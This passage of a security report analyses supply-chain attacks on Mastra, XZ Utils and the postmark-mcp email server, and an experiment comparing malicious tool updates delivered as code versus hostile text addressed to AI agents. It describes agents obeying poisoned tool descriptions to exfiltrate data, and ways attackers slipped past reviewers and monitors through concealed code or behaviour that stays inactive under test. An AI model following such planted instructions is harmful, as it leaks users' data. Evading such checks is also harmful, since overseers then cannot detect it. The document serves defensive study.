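Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. Palmer (2026) noted in *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* that Microsoft did not explain how the group had taken over the account.

Reports disagree about who owned the compromised npm account. Corneci identified the owner as a former contributor whose publishing rights Mastra had never revoked. npm's records showed that the account had published a few early versions in late 2024 and early 2025 and then stopped. But according to Mastra's own incident report, which Penligent summarises, the owner was a current employee who had received a message from a compromised LinkedIn account, joined a call and clicked a suspicious link.

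Mastra's version is more likely to be right, because the company should know who works there. The npm records are also consistent with it, since an employee would have had no reason to publish by hand once releases were automated. Either way, the account had kept publishing rights that nobody had used for more than a year.

Mastra required multi-factor authentication, but its package settings let anyone with an access token publish without it, so the requirement, like Cyberhaven's, did not help. Mastra has since removed the exception.

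### Scale and response

Nobody appears to have published a count of infected computers. Published counts of the malicious packages differ. Mastra's report and Wiz's *mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency* both give 116, Microsoft counted more than 140, and Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* gives 143. Penligent attributes the differences to timing and method, such as whether the count covers everything in npm's records or only packages published with the stolen token.

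Download figures are an even less reliable guide to the number of victims, because one installation can fetch several Mastra packages and only installations during the few hours of the attack could have received the malware. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) put the affected packages' combined downloads at over 1.1 million a week, and Chainguard put them at more than 30 million a month.

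By Mastra's account, the attacker used the stolen token to publish packages from 01:12 to 01:37 UTC, and the company found out at about 03:45. By 06:57 it had removed 110 of the malicious versions and deprecated the other six, which it couldn't remove. Deprecation warns users but doesn't prevent installation. Chainguard says the malicious versions were live for about 84 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with these times. That figure may instead refer to the 84 minutes from 01:12 to 02:36, when researchers saw new malicious versions appear.

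Mastra then published clean versions with higher numbers, because npm doesn't allow anyone to reuse the number of a removed version. Anyone who requested the latest release would get a safe one.

Lockfiles gave many existing users some protection. A lockfile pins a project's packages by recording the exact version of each one. Corneci explains that a project with a lockfile from before the attack was safe if it installed strictly from that file. New projects and developers who refreshed their lockfiles that morning did not have this protection.

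Microsoft also recommends switching off installation scripts. This would have stopped the attack even after the malicious package had been downloaded, but some legitimate packages need their scripts to work. A rule against installing very new packages would also have helped, because the malicious version of `easy-day-js` was only minutes old when the first Mastra packages listed it as a dependency. Such a rule would have helped less against XZ Utils unless the waiting period was longer than a month.

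### What three checks would have revealed

| Check | XZ Utils | Mastra |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, and made with the attacker's own key | Little, because an authorised account had published the packages |
| Provenance attestation | Nothing, because the maintainer prepared releases by hand | Missing from the malicious versions but present on legitimate ones |
| Comparison of release with source | An altered build script, among many harmless differences | A dependency that wasn't in the repository |

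A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Jia Tan, an XZ maintainer, signed the malicious archives. Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, as Björn Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list, so a check against that key would have passed.

The signatures were more useful once people knew whom to distrust. On the day of Freund's announcement, Liguori (2024) warned in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the attacker could have tampered with older releases too. Collin was able to reply that any archive with Collin's signature was Collin's own work.

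Microsoft spotted the Mastra attack from the way version 1.13.1 of the `mastra` package was published, even though the publisher's identity looked acceptable. GitHub's automated system had published every earlier version, but somebody published this one by hand, from an account whose email address was now with an anonymous provider.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of who built a package, from which source and by what process. It lets a computer check that difference. According to Chainguard, all of Mastra's legitimate releases had attestations and none of the malicious ones did, so requiring them would have blocked the attack. But Mastra did not require them, so a stolen token was still enough to publish.

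Attestations would have constrained the XZ attacker less. If the distributions had required an automated build from the public repository, Jia Tan could not have kept the trigger only in the archive. He or she could still have added it to the repository, and the attestation would then have been accurate. But other developers might have read the trigger there, which the attacker evidently wanted to avoid.

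Comparing the release with the source would have worked best for Mastra. The list of dependencies in a release should match the one in the repository, and a simple program can report an extra entry. For XZ, the same comparison would have produced a long list of normal differences. The altered script was a copy of a standard file that many projects include, so a reviewer would also have had to compare it with the standard version. Arch Linux avoided this problem by starting to build XZ directly from the repository on the day Freund alerted the distributions.

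These checks help little when the attacker controls the build process. On 11 May 2026, five weeks before the Mastra attack, somebody hijacked the automated build process of TanStack, another JavaScript project, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. All of them had valid attestations because the project's real build process had produced them, according to *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* by GDS K S. The same was true of ten malicious versions of a code-generating tool that August, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), and of a package in a campaign that Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described in September.

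## A trusted tool turned malicious by an update: postmark-mcp and a controlled experiment

In September 2025, the developer of `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email, released a working tool and then added a line that copied its users' emails to an outside address. The developer didn't need to steal an account, as the Mastra attacker did, or spend more than a year earning the right to publish, as Jia Tan did with XZ, because npm lets almost anyone publish a new package.

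### A copy with an extra recipient

Businesses use the Postmark service to send emails such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put an MCP server for Postmark on GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the server had four tools, which send an email, send one from a template, list the templates and report delivery statistics.

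Postmark had not published the server on npm, so the name was available. On 15 September an npm user called phanpak uploaded a copy of the code as `postmark-mcp`. The copied file still credited its original author, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies as a Postmark employee. Slack had a similar gap. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) noted that Slack had no official MCP server at the time, while PyPI had two unofficial packages with names that suggested one.

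By Koi's count, the first 15 versions of `postmark-mcp` did only what they were supposed to do. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put an extra address in the BCC field of outgoing emails, where other recipients could not see it.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the change. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but copies already installed kept sending emails to the extra address.

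Koi described postmark-mcp as part of developers' daily work and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. This one turned malicious after about two days, judging by the dates in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). The publisher released fifteen versions in that time, possibly to make the package look established, though a developer fixing early mistakes could leave the same record. The publisher's history was probably more reassuring than the package's. Semgrep found that the linked GitHub profile seemed to belong to a genuine, active developer, and the npm account had 31 other packages.

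### How many people did it affect?

The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads. This is the firmest number available, but it isn't a count of victims, since it presumably includes downloads of the clean versions, repeat downloads by the same people, and downloads by automated systems that never sent an email.

Koi's larger and more alarming figures are estimates, which the company itself called guesses:

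| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads | Recorded total |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Koi's report, and roughly consistent with the total for a package that was online for about ten days |
| 300 organisations | Koi's guess that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, with each download counted as a separate organisation |
| 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day | Koi's guess that each of those organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day |

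Infosecurity Magazine repeated the estimate of 300 organisations but based it on 15,000 users, which looks like a slip for 1,500.

Koi also wrote that the package copied every email, which is slightly too broad. Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, the last release, which adds the extra recipient in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the tool for emails based on templates. Emails that a company's other software sent through Postmark without this package were not affected, and these probably include many password resets and receipts. The emails sent with the ordinary tool could still have contained passwords, contracts or customers' personal details.

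### Why this was malicious code and not tool poisoning

Some accounts describe the attack as if the package had given hostile instructions to a model. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported that the added line "told agents using it to quietly BCC" the developer's server. Koi's post is inconsistent, since in one passage an assistant obeys a tool's instruction to copy everything to a strange address, and in another the assistant cannot detect the extra recipient.

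The published code shows that the second version is right. An email went through these steps:

1. The model read the tool's name, `sendEmail`, and short notes on its eight input fields, such as "Recipient email address". The tool had no longer description, and nothing in the notes was hostile. None of the fields was for blind copies.

2. The model filled in the recipient, the subject and the text, and the application sent the call to the server.

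3. The server's code built the email from these inputs and added the outside address.

4. Postmark delivered the email to both addresses.

5. The server returned a success message with the recipient and the subject. It left out the extra address.

The tool's code copied the email without any instruction to the model or decision by it. The email would have leaked in the same way if a person had typed the same inputs into a form connected to this code. Snyk therefore called the attack a code backdoor and distinguished it from context poisoning. OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists it as malicious code in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

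Invariant Labs' email experiment had much the same result, but there the agent itself wrote the attacker's address into the call to the email tool, so a user who read the whole input could have noticed it. A user of `postmark-mcp` could have read every description and checked every input without seeing anything wrong, because the evidence was in the package's code and the records of sent mail.

This difference affects which defences work. Snyk recommended its MCP-Scan program, which looks for signs of tool poisoning, while acknowledging that this attack had worked differently. Such a program can help a company identify which servers it has installed, but a search for hostile wording in this server's descriptions would have found none. A model with better safety training would have sent the same emails. Semgrep pointed out that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.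 A user who had kept version 1.0.15 would also have been safe.

### Rug pulls in text and in code

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* classifies `postmark-mcp` as a rug pull. Users commonly set their applications to run the latest version of a server, so they received the malicious version automatically, much as Cyberhaven's customers did. But people who first installed the package after 17 September had a malicious copy from the start. They may have been the larger group, because the package was harmless for such a short time.

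The term "rug pull" refers to when a tool changes, not how it does harm, so it covers changes to text as well as code. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler for signed tool definitions, defines a rug pull as a provider changing what an approved tool does, or what data it uses, after the user has consented. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, classifies replaced descriptions, backdoored code, redirected server addresses and compromised dependencies as rug pulls.

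| | Rug pull in text | Rug pull in code |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiment | `postmark-mcp` |
| What changed | A tool's description | The server's code |
| What carried out the hostile step | The agent, by calling the WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number | The server, after an ordinary call from the agent |
| Would pinning the description have detected it? | Yes | No |

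Users are unlikely to notice either kind of change unaided. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), MCP gives applications no built-in way to detect that a server has changed its tool definitions since the user approved them. The MCP registry, a public list of servers, doesn't help much because it keeps no record of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers in the registry. It could track changes in a server's general description, package names and web addresses, but not in its tools.

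A change in code is even harder to notice. The developer of `postmark-mcp` had to publish a new package, which Koi could compare with the previous one, but the operator of a remote server can replace its code without publishing anything or changing the tool's name or description.

### An experiment that varied timing and method

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared rug pulls in text and code. They varied whether a tool was malicious at admission or only after an update, and whether it did harm through its code or through text addressed to the model. They ran all four combinations in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In the main comparison, all seven used the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

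The researchers wrote their own tools rather than alter anyone's real software, partly for ethical reasons. The main tool tidied text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The user asked the agent to clean up a passage, and the attack had one of three unrelated goals: send a file of fake login details to a server, place an order with a test service, or replace the contents of a research note with particular words. The researchers didn't count a suspicious tool call alone as a success; the details had to have arrived, the order had to exist, or the note had to contain the specified words.

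In the code conditions, the tool did the extra job during an ordinary call and returned the cleaned text as usual. In the text conditions, its description contained instructions for the model to make an additional tool call.

The researchers also added an admission review, which the frameworks don't normally include. Before a tool's first use, a program based on Cisco's MCP Scanner and the same GLM model examined it, and the agent could use the tool only if it passed. In the update conditions, the program reviewed the clean first version, but the malicious second version got no review.

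| | Harm through the tool's code | Harm through text addressed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious at admission | Like installing `postmark-mcp` after 17 September. Attack success rate: 0% | Like Invariant Labs' addition tool. Attack success rate: 2.9% |
| Malicious after an update | Like `postmark-mcp` for its earliest users. Attack success rate: 100.0% | Like Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiment. Attack success rate: 20.2% |

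Each rate covers 2,100 planned tasks, which the researchers ran in 105 rounds of 20. The 100.0% figure comes from their main text, but their detailed results show two failures, which makes it 99.9%.

None of the seven frameworks examined the updated code before running it. This finding is more informative than the high rate for updated code, which is unsurprising because a program does what its author wrote. The agents also returned the complete cleaned text in 99.6% of these tasks, so users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

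The rate applies only to updates that have reached the user. Kan and colleagues loaded each malicious version themselves, for instance by restarting the server or reconnecting to it. They didn't measure how many real users would receive such an update, or how an attacker would persuade people to install the tool.

### Why updated text succeeded less often

Changed descriptions failed mostly because the model didn't act on them. In 1,440 of the 2,060 tasks run with a changed description, the agent called the ordinary tool and made no recorded attempt at the additional call.

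The framework made a large difference. With the same model and the same hostile description, the agent made an additional call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that each framework's instructions affect whether the model treats the added text as part of the normal procedure. Shaikh and Montaruli also saw large differences between frameworks for some models, although these mostly cancelled out across all 18 models.

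The average of 20.2% is less precise than one would expect from 2,100 tasks, because tasks in the same round tended to succeed or fail together. A rate of 20% in one framework often meant that every task succeeded in one of the five rounds and every task failed in the other four. Different outcomes in a few rounds would have changed the average noticeably.

The success rate also depends on the scoring. In 196 tasks, the agent overwrote the research note with the cleaned text instead of the attacker's words. Kan and colleagues counted these as failures because the attacker didn't get the specified result, but the user would still have lost the note. If every overwritten note counted as a success, the rate for updated text would be about 29.5%.

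However, the researchers' software automatically approved any call that a framework asked it to confirm. A real user might have refused an extra call that had nothing to do with cleaning text. Updated code makes no such call, so the user would have seen only a request to run the text cleaner.

### Where the abstract's 97.6% comes from

The paper's abstract gives an overall attack success rate of 97.6% for updated code, lower than the 100.0% in the main comparison. Kan and colleagues don't explain the calculation, but the number matches an average over 42 settings. Of these, 21 are the combinations of framework and goal in the main comparison. The other 21 test the login-details attack in all seven frameworks with other models: Qwen-3.8-27B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning.

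Those other models averaged 95.2%. Updated text averaged 12.5% over the same 42 settings, which accounts for the 85.1-percentage-point gap between the two methods that the paper's introduction reports.

Updated code does depend on the model to call the tool correctly. Kan and colleagues also tested a tool that calculated statistics from tables, and the attack's success rate fell to 60% in one setting. In the failures they examined from the note-overwriting tests, the model had passed the data in the wrong format, without recognising an attack, and the tool stopped before doing either its proper job or the attacker's.

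### What the admission review achieved

The reviewer withheld the tool in all 105 rounds where the code was malicious at admission, and in 95 of the 105 rounds where the description was malicious. It rejected most of these tools outright, and the researchers withheld the rest because it couldn't reach a verdict on them.

The success rates at admission were therefore low because the reviewer blocked malicious tools, not because the agents resisted them. When the researchers ran malicious versions of the tools without any check, the attack succeeded in all 1,200 tasks. Whether a tool was malicious from the start or became so later mattered because only the first kind was reviewed in its malicious form.

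In the ten rounds where hostile descriptions passed review, the attacker succeeded in 60 of 200 tasks (30%). That isn't far from the rate for updated text, though ten rounds are too few for a close comparison.

These results also depended on the reviewer being able to read the code. Kan and colleagues made a second set of tools that behaved the same way but had their code concealed, so that it was hard to read but still ran. Honest developers sometimes do this too, to protect their code from copying. With the malicious code concealed, the reviewer rejected none of the tools at admission, and the attacks succeeded in 96.7% of tasks. The 0% in the grid therefore applies only to attacks whose code was not concealed.

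### Checking the update

The obvious remedy is to check each new version before running it. Kan and colleagues tried three ways of doing so. One compared the new file with the approved one, another had a model review the new code, and the third ran the tool in isolation and monitored its actions. They tested each on malicious versions of their tools and on harmless ones:

| Check | Malicious versions | Harmless versions |
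|---|---|---|
| File comparison, lenient setting | Blocked 1 of 3 | Passed all 40 |
| File comparison, strict setting | Blocked 3 of 3 | Blocked 22 of 40 |
| Code review, readable code | Rejected 98.3%, and no attack succeeded | Passed all 100 |
| Code review, concealed code | Rejected 6.7%, and 85.0% of attacks succeeded | Rejected 7 of 100 and reached no verdict on 2 |
| Monitored execution | Raised an alert in 30 of 30 runs, but missed an attack that stayed inactive during the test | Raised no alert in 30 runs |

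Ordinary pinning would have blocked every malicious update, but also every repair and improvement until somebody approved the new version. Such approvals would be needed often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers of MCP servers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial sample by the latest version and retired another 22.1%.

The researchers tried file comparison as a compromise. They used a hash that, unlike an ordinary one, gives similar results for similar files. The difference between two results measures the distance between the files, and the check accepts an update if that distance is below a chosen limit.

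No distance limit blocked all three malicious updates while allowing every harmless one. The malicious updates had distances of 145, 156 and 233. Harmless updates that added a feature ranged from 173 to 221, so any limit that allowed all of them also allowed the attacks at 145 and 156. The strict setting blocked every update with a new feature. The same problem arose with real software, where a limit high enough to accept one past update to Amazon's MCP servers would have accepted all three attacks.

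A malicious change can also be very small. In a separate test on a file from a real server, one had a distance of 9, compared with 22 for a routine update. The single line in `postmark-mcp` would presumably have passed a check based on file distance too. Distance measures how much of a file has changed, which has little to do with whether the change is harmful.

Code review did much better as long as the code was readable. It would probably have had a fair chance of catching `postmark-mcp`, whose developer made no attempt to hide the added line. The reviewer needs to see the whole file, though. In a further test, the researchers gave it only a 2,000-character excerpt that left out the malicious part, and it passed each of the three readable malicious versions in all five reviews.

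Two other scanners seem to have responded to whether code was concealed rather than to what it did. SkillFortify rejected every readable package, harmless or malicious, and accepted every concealed one. NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the reverse. A company could use SkillSpector to refuse all concealed code, which would have stopped the concealed attacks but would also block harmless tools whose developers conceal their code to protect it. The test included only three malicious packages and 20 harmless ones, too few to show how the scanners would perform on software in general.

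Concealment alone defeated two of the three checks but not monitored execution, because the monitor recorded what the tool did instead of reading its code. However, it can only record what happens during the test. Kan and colleagues built an update that did nothing harmful in the isolated environment but carried out the attack in ordinary use, and the monitor passed it in all five runs. Code review caught the readable form of this update, but neither check caught the concealed form.

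The monitor raised no false alarms in the 30 harmless runs, but those runs used the original version of the tool. They don't measure how often the monitor would flag an honest update that changes the tool's behavior by adding a function, such as fetching images from the web in a text cleaner.

Kan and colleagues present the time and expense of monitoring as another obstacle. An audit of a long document took 113 seconds on average, about six times as long as an earlier code review, and cost roughly 0.7 US cents in model fees. That seems affordable for a store that checks each update once for all its users. The burden would be greater if every user's computer had to repeat the audit, or if each update needed many runs to look for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

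### Permission to do the job

Kan and colleagues recommend tying approval to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change requires a new decision. They also recommend limiting what each tool may do while it runs, because a correct record of which code is running doesn't make that code safe.

Such limits suit their text cleaner well because it doesn't need to read login details, contact a server or write to other files. A system that denied it these permissions would have stopped all three attacks, even if no one had noticed the malicious code.

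They suit `postmark-mcp` less well, because its legitimate job was to send email through Postmark, and the theft used the same permission. A limit would also have had to control the recipients, for instance by comparing the addresses on the outgoing email with those in the agent's call.

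## What the attacks share and where they differ

The malicious update to `postmark-mcp` and Invariant Labs' email experiment both exposed a user's email to a stranger, the first through code and the second through text. The table below compares ten cases on the five questions about control, trust, execution, permissions and visibility. An asterisk marks a demonstration by researchers.

| Case | Who controlled the hostile material | When the victim came to trust it | Text or code | Whose permissions it used | What the user could see |
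|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition tool* | The server's author | On connecting the server | Text | The agent's | A request to add two numbers |
| Fact-of-the-day tool and WhatsApp* | The server's author | On approving an earlier description | Text | The agent's, through WhatsApp | A greeting and an unfamiliar phone number |
| GitHub issue* | Anyone with a GitHub account | Never | Text | The agent's, through the user's GitHub account | The pull request, if they read it before approving |
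| Web page and ChatGPT plugins* | The page's author | Never | Text | ChatGPT's, through the user's email | No request for confirmation |
| Instruction file in Downloads | Unknown, possibly a website | On trusting the folder | Text, then code | The agent's, then the user's | What looked like engineering guidelines |
| Cyberhaven's extension | An intruder with permission to publish | On installing the genuine extension | Code | The extension's | A working extension |
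| Urban VPN Proxy | The publisher | For many, on installing an earlier version | Code | The extension's | A working VPN, and a privacy policy |
| XZ Utils | A maintainer | Before the backdoor existed | Code | The remote-login program's | Slightly slower logins |
| Mastra | An intruder with a publishing account | On choosing Mastra | Code | Those of whoever ran the installation | A normal installation |
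| `postmark-mcp` | The publisher | On installing it, for some before the change | Code | The server's, through Postmark | A normal email and a success message |

The addition tool is the only case in which every victim approved something that was already hostile. Nobody approved the GitHub issue or the web page. In the other seven cases, at least some victims had earlier trusted a harmless version, a reputable project or a folder. Advice to inspect things carefully before installing them would have protected few of these people.

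The text attacks all used the agent's permissions, so the possible harm depended on what else the agent was connected to. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which a hostile calendar event led to serious harm because the agent also had a tool for running code.

The attack changed category partway through. At first the attacker depended on a model following the instruction file, but once the agent had installed the package, they no longer needed the model.

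All four demonstrations used text, while the five cases that used only code reached the public. Criminals have also used hostile text, in the instruction file and the Deadbugz campaign, but code has caused most of the known damage. They may prefer code because it is more reliable. Code may also be easier to find afterwards, since a malicious package leaves copies that anyone can examine, while the operator of a remote server can quietly restore the original description.

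Huang and colleagues cite a study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which would make it common. If that figure comes from an automatic scan, many of the cases could be false alarms. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner, for example, flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

### One company's email, exposed in four ways

Suppose a small company has an AI assistant connected to its email and to another developer's tool for adding numbers. The owner asks the assistant to send a customer a price quotation.

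The attack could come from a stranger's email to the company, containing instructions to forward recent quotations to another address. The assistant reads the email while looking through the inbox for the customer's last question, then forwards the quotations with the company's own email tool. The attacker needs to know only the company's email address.

The attack could also come from the addition tool's description, as in Invariant Labs' experiment. The description claims that all email has to go through a particular address, so the assistant sends the quotation there. This attacker had to get the company to connect the tool. But the description is in the assistant's context every session, so it can affect every email the assistant sends, whatever is in the inbox.

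When the package has been altered, as in `postmark-mcp`, the assistant fills in the customer's address correctly, but the email tool's code adds a hidden recipient.

A browser extension could steal the company's email even if the company had never used AI. When the owner opens the customer's reply on a webmail page, an extension with access to that page can copy it. If the owner talks to the assistant in a browser, the extension could also copy the quotation from that conversation, as Urban VPN's code copied conversations with chatbots.

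These attacks leave evidence in different places. A hostile message or a poisoned description would put a wrong address in the assistant's record of tool calls. An altered package would leave that record looking normal, although the records of sent mail should include the hidden recipient. The extension, which sends nothing by email, would not show up in either record.

The company can't tell from a wrong address in a tool call whether the instruction came from a hostile message or a hostile tool description. To find out, it would need a copy of everything the model had read.

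### Is tool poisoning a kind of prompt injection?

Invariant Labs introduced tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection, and Willison agrees, as do Huang and colleagues. It counts as one because a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following, wherever the text comes from. Huang and colleagues add that although a tool runs on the server, the exploitation takes place in the model, on the user's side of the connection.

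This view encourages defenders to look at every route by which text can reach the model, because protecting only one would leave the others open. sammorrowdrums's *MCP Vulnerability Catalog* uses the category "context-layer attacks" for hostile text in tool descriptions, tool outputs and the general instructions a server can supply.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, has separate entries for tool poisoning, software supply-chain attacks and prompt injection in its MCP list, which was still in beta in November 2026. Separate entries are useful in a large organisation, where different people may choose the tools, manage the software packages and decide what outside content an agent can read.

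The boundaries between OWASP's entries are less clear than their titles suggest. Its definition of tool poisoning covers compromised "tools, plugins, or their outputs", so hostile instructions in a tool's result could belong there or under prompt injection. (The list also has an entry for "shadow MCP servers", which are servers that staff set up without approval. They have nothing to do with tool shadowing.)

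The choice of category can affect how serious a problem looks. Huang and colleagues write that they concentrated on tool poisoning partly because it ranks first on OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. But the first entry on that list is prompt injection, as they say elsewhere in the paper. Tool poisoning ranks first only if it is counted as a kind of prompt injection, and most prompt injection has nothing to do with tool descriptions.

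*MCP-38* groups threats by remedy, which helps a defender decide what to build. The remedy for poisoned descriptions is to check and clean up the tool information that servers provide. For indirect prompt injection it is to isolate outside content, and for rug pulls and supply-chain attacks it is to require signatures and proof of identity. But the catalogue lists hostile instructions in files and web pages under both of the first two remedies, with a different name in each, so a defender could count the same problem twice.

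Its developers also explain why they didn't simply use MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known catalogue of attackers' methods. They would have had to put description poisoning under supply-chain compromise, although the two work in completely different ways.

One could also classify the attacks by the control that failed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has categories such as missing integrity checks, badly designed privileges and insufficient logging. These would help a company audit its own systems, but they are less useful for identifying what kind of attack has just happened.

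Shaikh and Montaruli extend the term "tool poisoning" to attacks through a tool's results. They argue, reasonably, that a hostile server controls both its descriptions and its results, and that MCP delivers both to the model in a standard format. A server with a harmless description can still attack through its results.

The broader use of "tool poisoning" causes confusion when the server is honest. Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* uses an attack on users of the database service Supabase as its example of tool poisoning, although the hostile text was in customer support tickets. The guide recommends signing tool definitions, which would not have helped because the attacker never changed the definition. Its other advice, to treat all tool output as untrusted, does fit the case.

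The narrow definition is better for choosing defences, because a tool's description has a known source, changes fairly rarely and can be compared with an approved copy, whereas support tickets and emails come from anyone and are supposed to be different every time. The broader definition is still useful for testing the model, which has to cope with hostile text from all of these sources.

### Has someone who installs a hostile server already lost?

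Shaikh and Montaruli reported a problem in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. (AutoGen is separate from AG2, the framework they tested.) Microsoft rejected the report because "the attacker must already control the MCP server", and AutoGen's documentation treats such servers as trusted. This is an objection to worrying about tool poisoning at all, on the grounds that once a user has installed a hostile server, its author can already do what they like and the tool's description hardly matters.

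The objection is strong for a local server that runs without restrictions. According to the Model Context Protocol's security policy, "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". In Willison's simplified version of the addition tool, the description includes an instruction for the model to fetch a private file, and a line of the tool's code then sends the contents to an outside website. On the user's own laptop, that code could have read the file without the model's help.

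Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their tests with local servers, so the objection applies to their own set-up. They point out that a remote server would deliver the same text in the same format. Models would probably respond to it similarly, but the study didn't test this.

#### Remote servers

The objection is much weaker for remote servers, because their code can't open the user's files without the agent's help. An attacker who controls the server has a way to influence the user's agent, but this is far less than control of the user's computer.

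Microsoft was probably referring to the warning in its *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench* that developers should connect only to trusted MCP servers. The warning emphasizes local servers because they run commands on the developer's computer. But the component also connects to remote servers, where that reason doesn't apply and hostile text is a larger part of the danger.

Remote servers are common enough for this to matter. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 of them, 40.55% of which required no authentication. They take this as evidence that hostile servers alongside legitimate ones are a realistic threat, but the inference is somewhat weak, since open access to a server doesn't necessarily let people alter it.

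A remote server may also have been honest when the user connected to it and changed its tool description later. Schneider notes that the user's consent then refers to a description that no longer exists. It makes little sense to say that this user was already compromised when they approved a harmless tool.

#### Sandboxed servers

Running a local server in a sandbox, with no access to private files or the internet, prevents most of what malicious code could do. But the server's description still reaches the model, which works outside the sandbox and may have access to the files and the internet. Shaikh and Montaruli make the same point about smolagents, which can isolate the code it runs but still gives the model every description in full.

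MCP's security policy leaves isolation to whoever runs the server, and warns that the standard local connection "is not a sandbox". A user who follows good security advice and isolates the server's code can still be exposed to malicious instructions in the text it supplies.

#### Other tools' permissions

An agent can sometimes reach things that even unrestricted code on the user's laptop can't. For example, the user's assistant might run on another company's computers, which also store the login token for the user's email. Code on the laptop might have no way to get that token, but a poisoned tool description can get the assistant to send an email without revealing the token.

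The MCP project's post on tool labels treats risk as a property of the whole session, because people routinely combine tools from several servers. A user who evaluates each server separately still doesn't know what one server's text can make the agent do with another's tools.

Some attackers don't need to control a server. Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio that can no longer be exploited, and warned that "localhost stops being a trust boundary" once an agent can both browse the web and use privileged programs on the same computer. Keeping a program on the user's own machine then no longer keeps outsiders away from it.

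Microsoft's reply would also be true of any trojaned extension, because the attacker already controls the extension. Browsers still limit what extensions can do. Agents could place similar limits between servers, and until they do, connecting a server takes much more trust than most users probably realise.

### What code gains over text

An attacker who can run code on the right computer has little reason to rely on text, because text works only if the model follows it. In the experiment by Kan and colleagues, nearly every attack through updated code worked, compared with about a fifth of those through updated text. The success rate of text attacks varies enormously between models, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that any model update could change it. An attacker could therefore spend weeks on a description that suddenly stops working.

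Text can also reveal the attack. A model that notices a hostile description may refuse and tell the user why, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Even when the attack works, the agent's tool call may contain an unfamiliar address or a suspicious file name. The model had nothing to notice or report in the `postmark-mcp` attack.

Malicious code can also keep running when nobody is using an agent. The Mastra attackers installed a program that restarted whenever the user logged in. A poisoned tool description, by contrast, does nothing until an application loads it into a model's context.

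Malicious text can influence an agent on a computer where the attacker can't run code, and can make the agent use accounts that the attacker can't log in to. A sensible attacker would therefore use code on an unrestricted local server, and text when a remote connection or a sandbox keeps code from reaching the user's files.

A remote server can also combine malicious code with a poisoned description. The code can copy whatever the agent sends in ordinary use, which requires no hostile text. The description can make the agent send more than the task needs, such as the private key in Invariant Labs' first experiment.

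### Who should check the descriptions?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected. The replies, as the researchers quote or summarise them, pass the responsibility along:

| Who replied | What the report was about | Reply | Who is left to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MCP project | Rug pulls | Protection comes from reviewing tool calls in the application | Application developers and users |
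| LangChain | Authenticity of data | The library should pass on what the server supplies, unchanged | Not specified |
| LangChain | Missing checks on tool inputs | The software works as intended | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Changes to a tool's input schema in AutoGen | The attacker must already control a trusted server | Whoever connects the server |
| deepset, which makes Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet servers like any other outside service | Whoever connects the server |

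The MCP project wrote that protection against rug pulls was "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The project is right that users can't rely on a notification, since a dishonest server could just not send one. But reviewing calls is weaker protection than it sounds. In the WhatsApp experiment, Cursor showed the call but left the stolen messages off the screen. Shaikh and Montaruli also observe that the confirmation feature in the Agno framework asks users to approve an action without telling them what caused it.

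LangChain called its library "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This position has some merit, because developers need to know that a connecting library won't silently rewrite what passes through it, and a library can't determine which instructions are legitimate for a particular application. But it could offer a check that developers can switch on. AutoGen already lets developers replace a tool's description with their own, although the server's notes on the input fields still go through unchanged.

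LangChain's other rejection is less relevant to tool poisoning. That report concerned checks on whether a tool's inputs have the right form, and a stolen key in a text field would pass them. The five reports covered several problems, so the responses were not all refusals to deal with poisoned descriptions.

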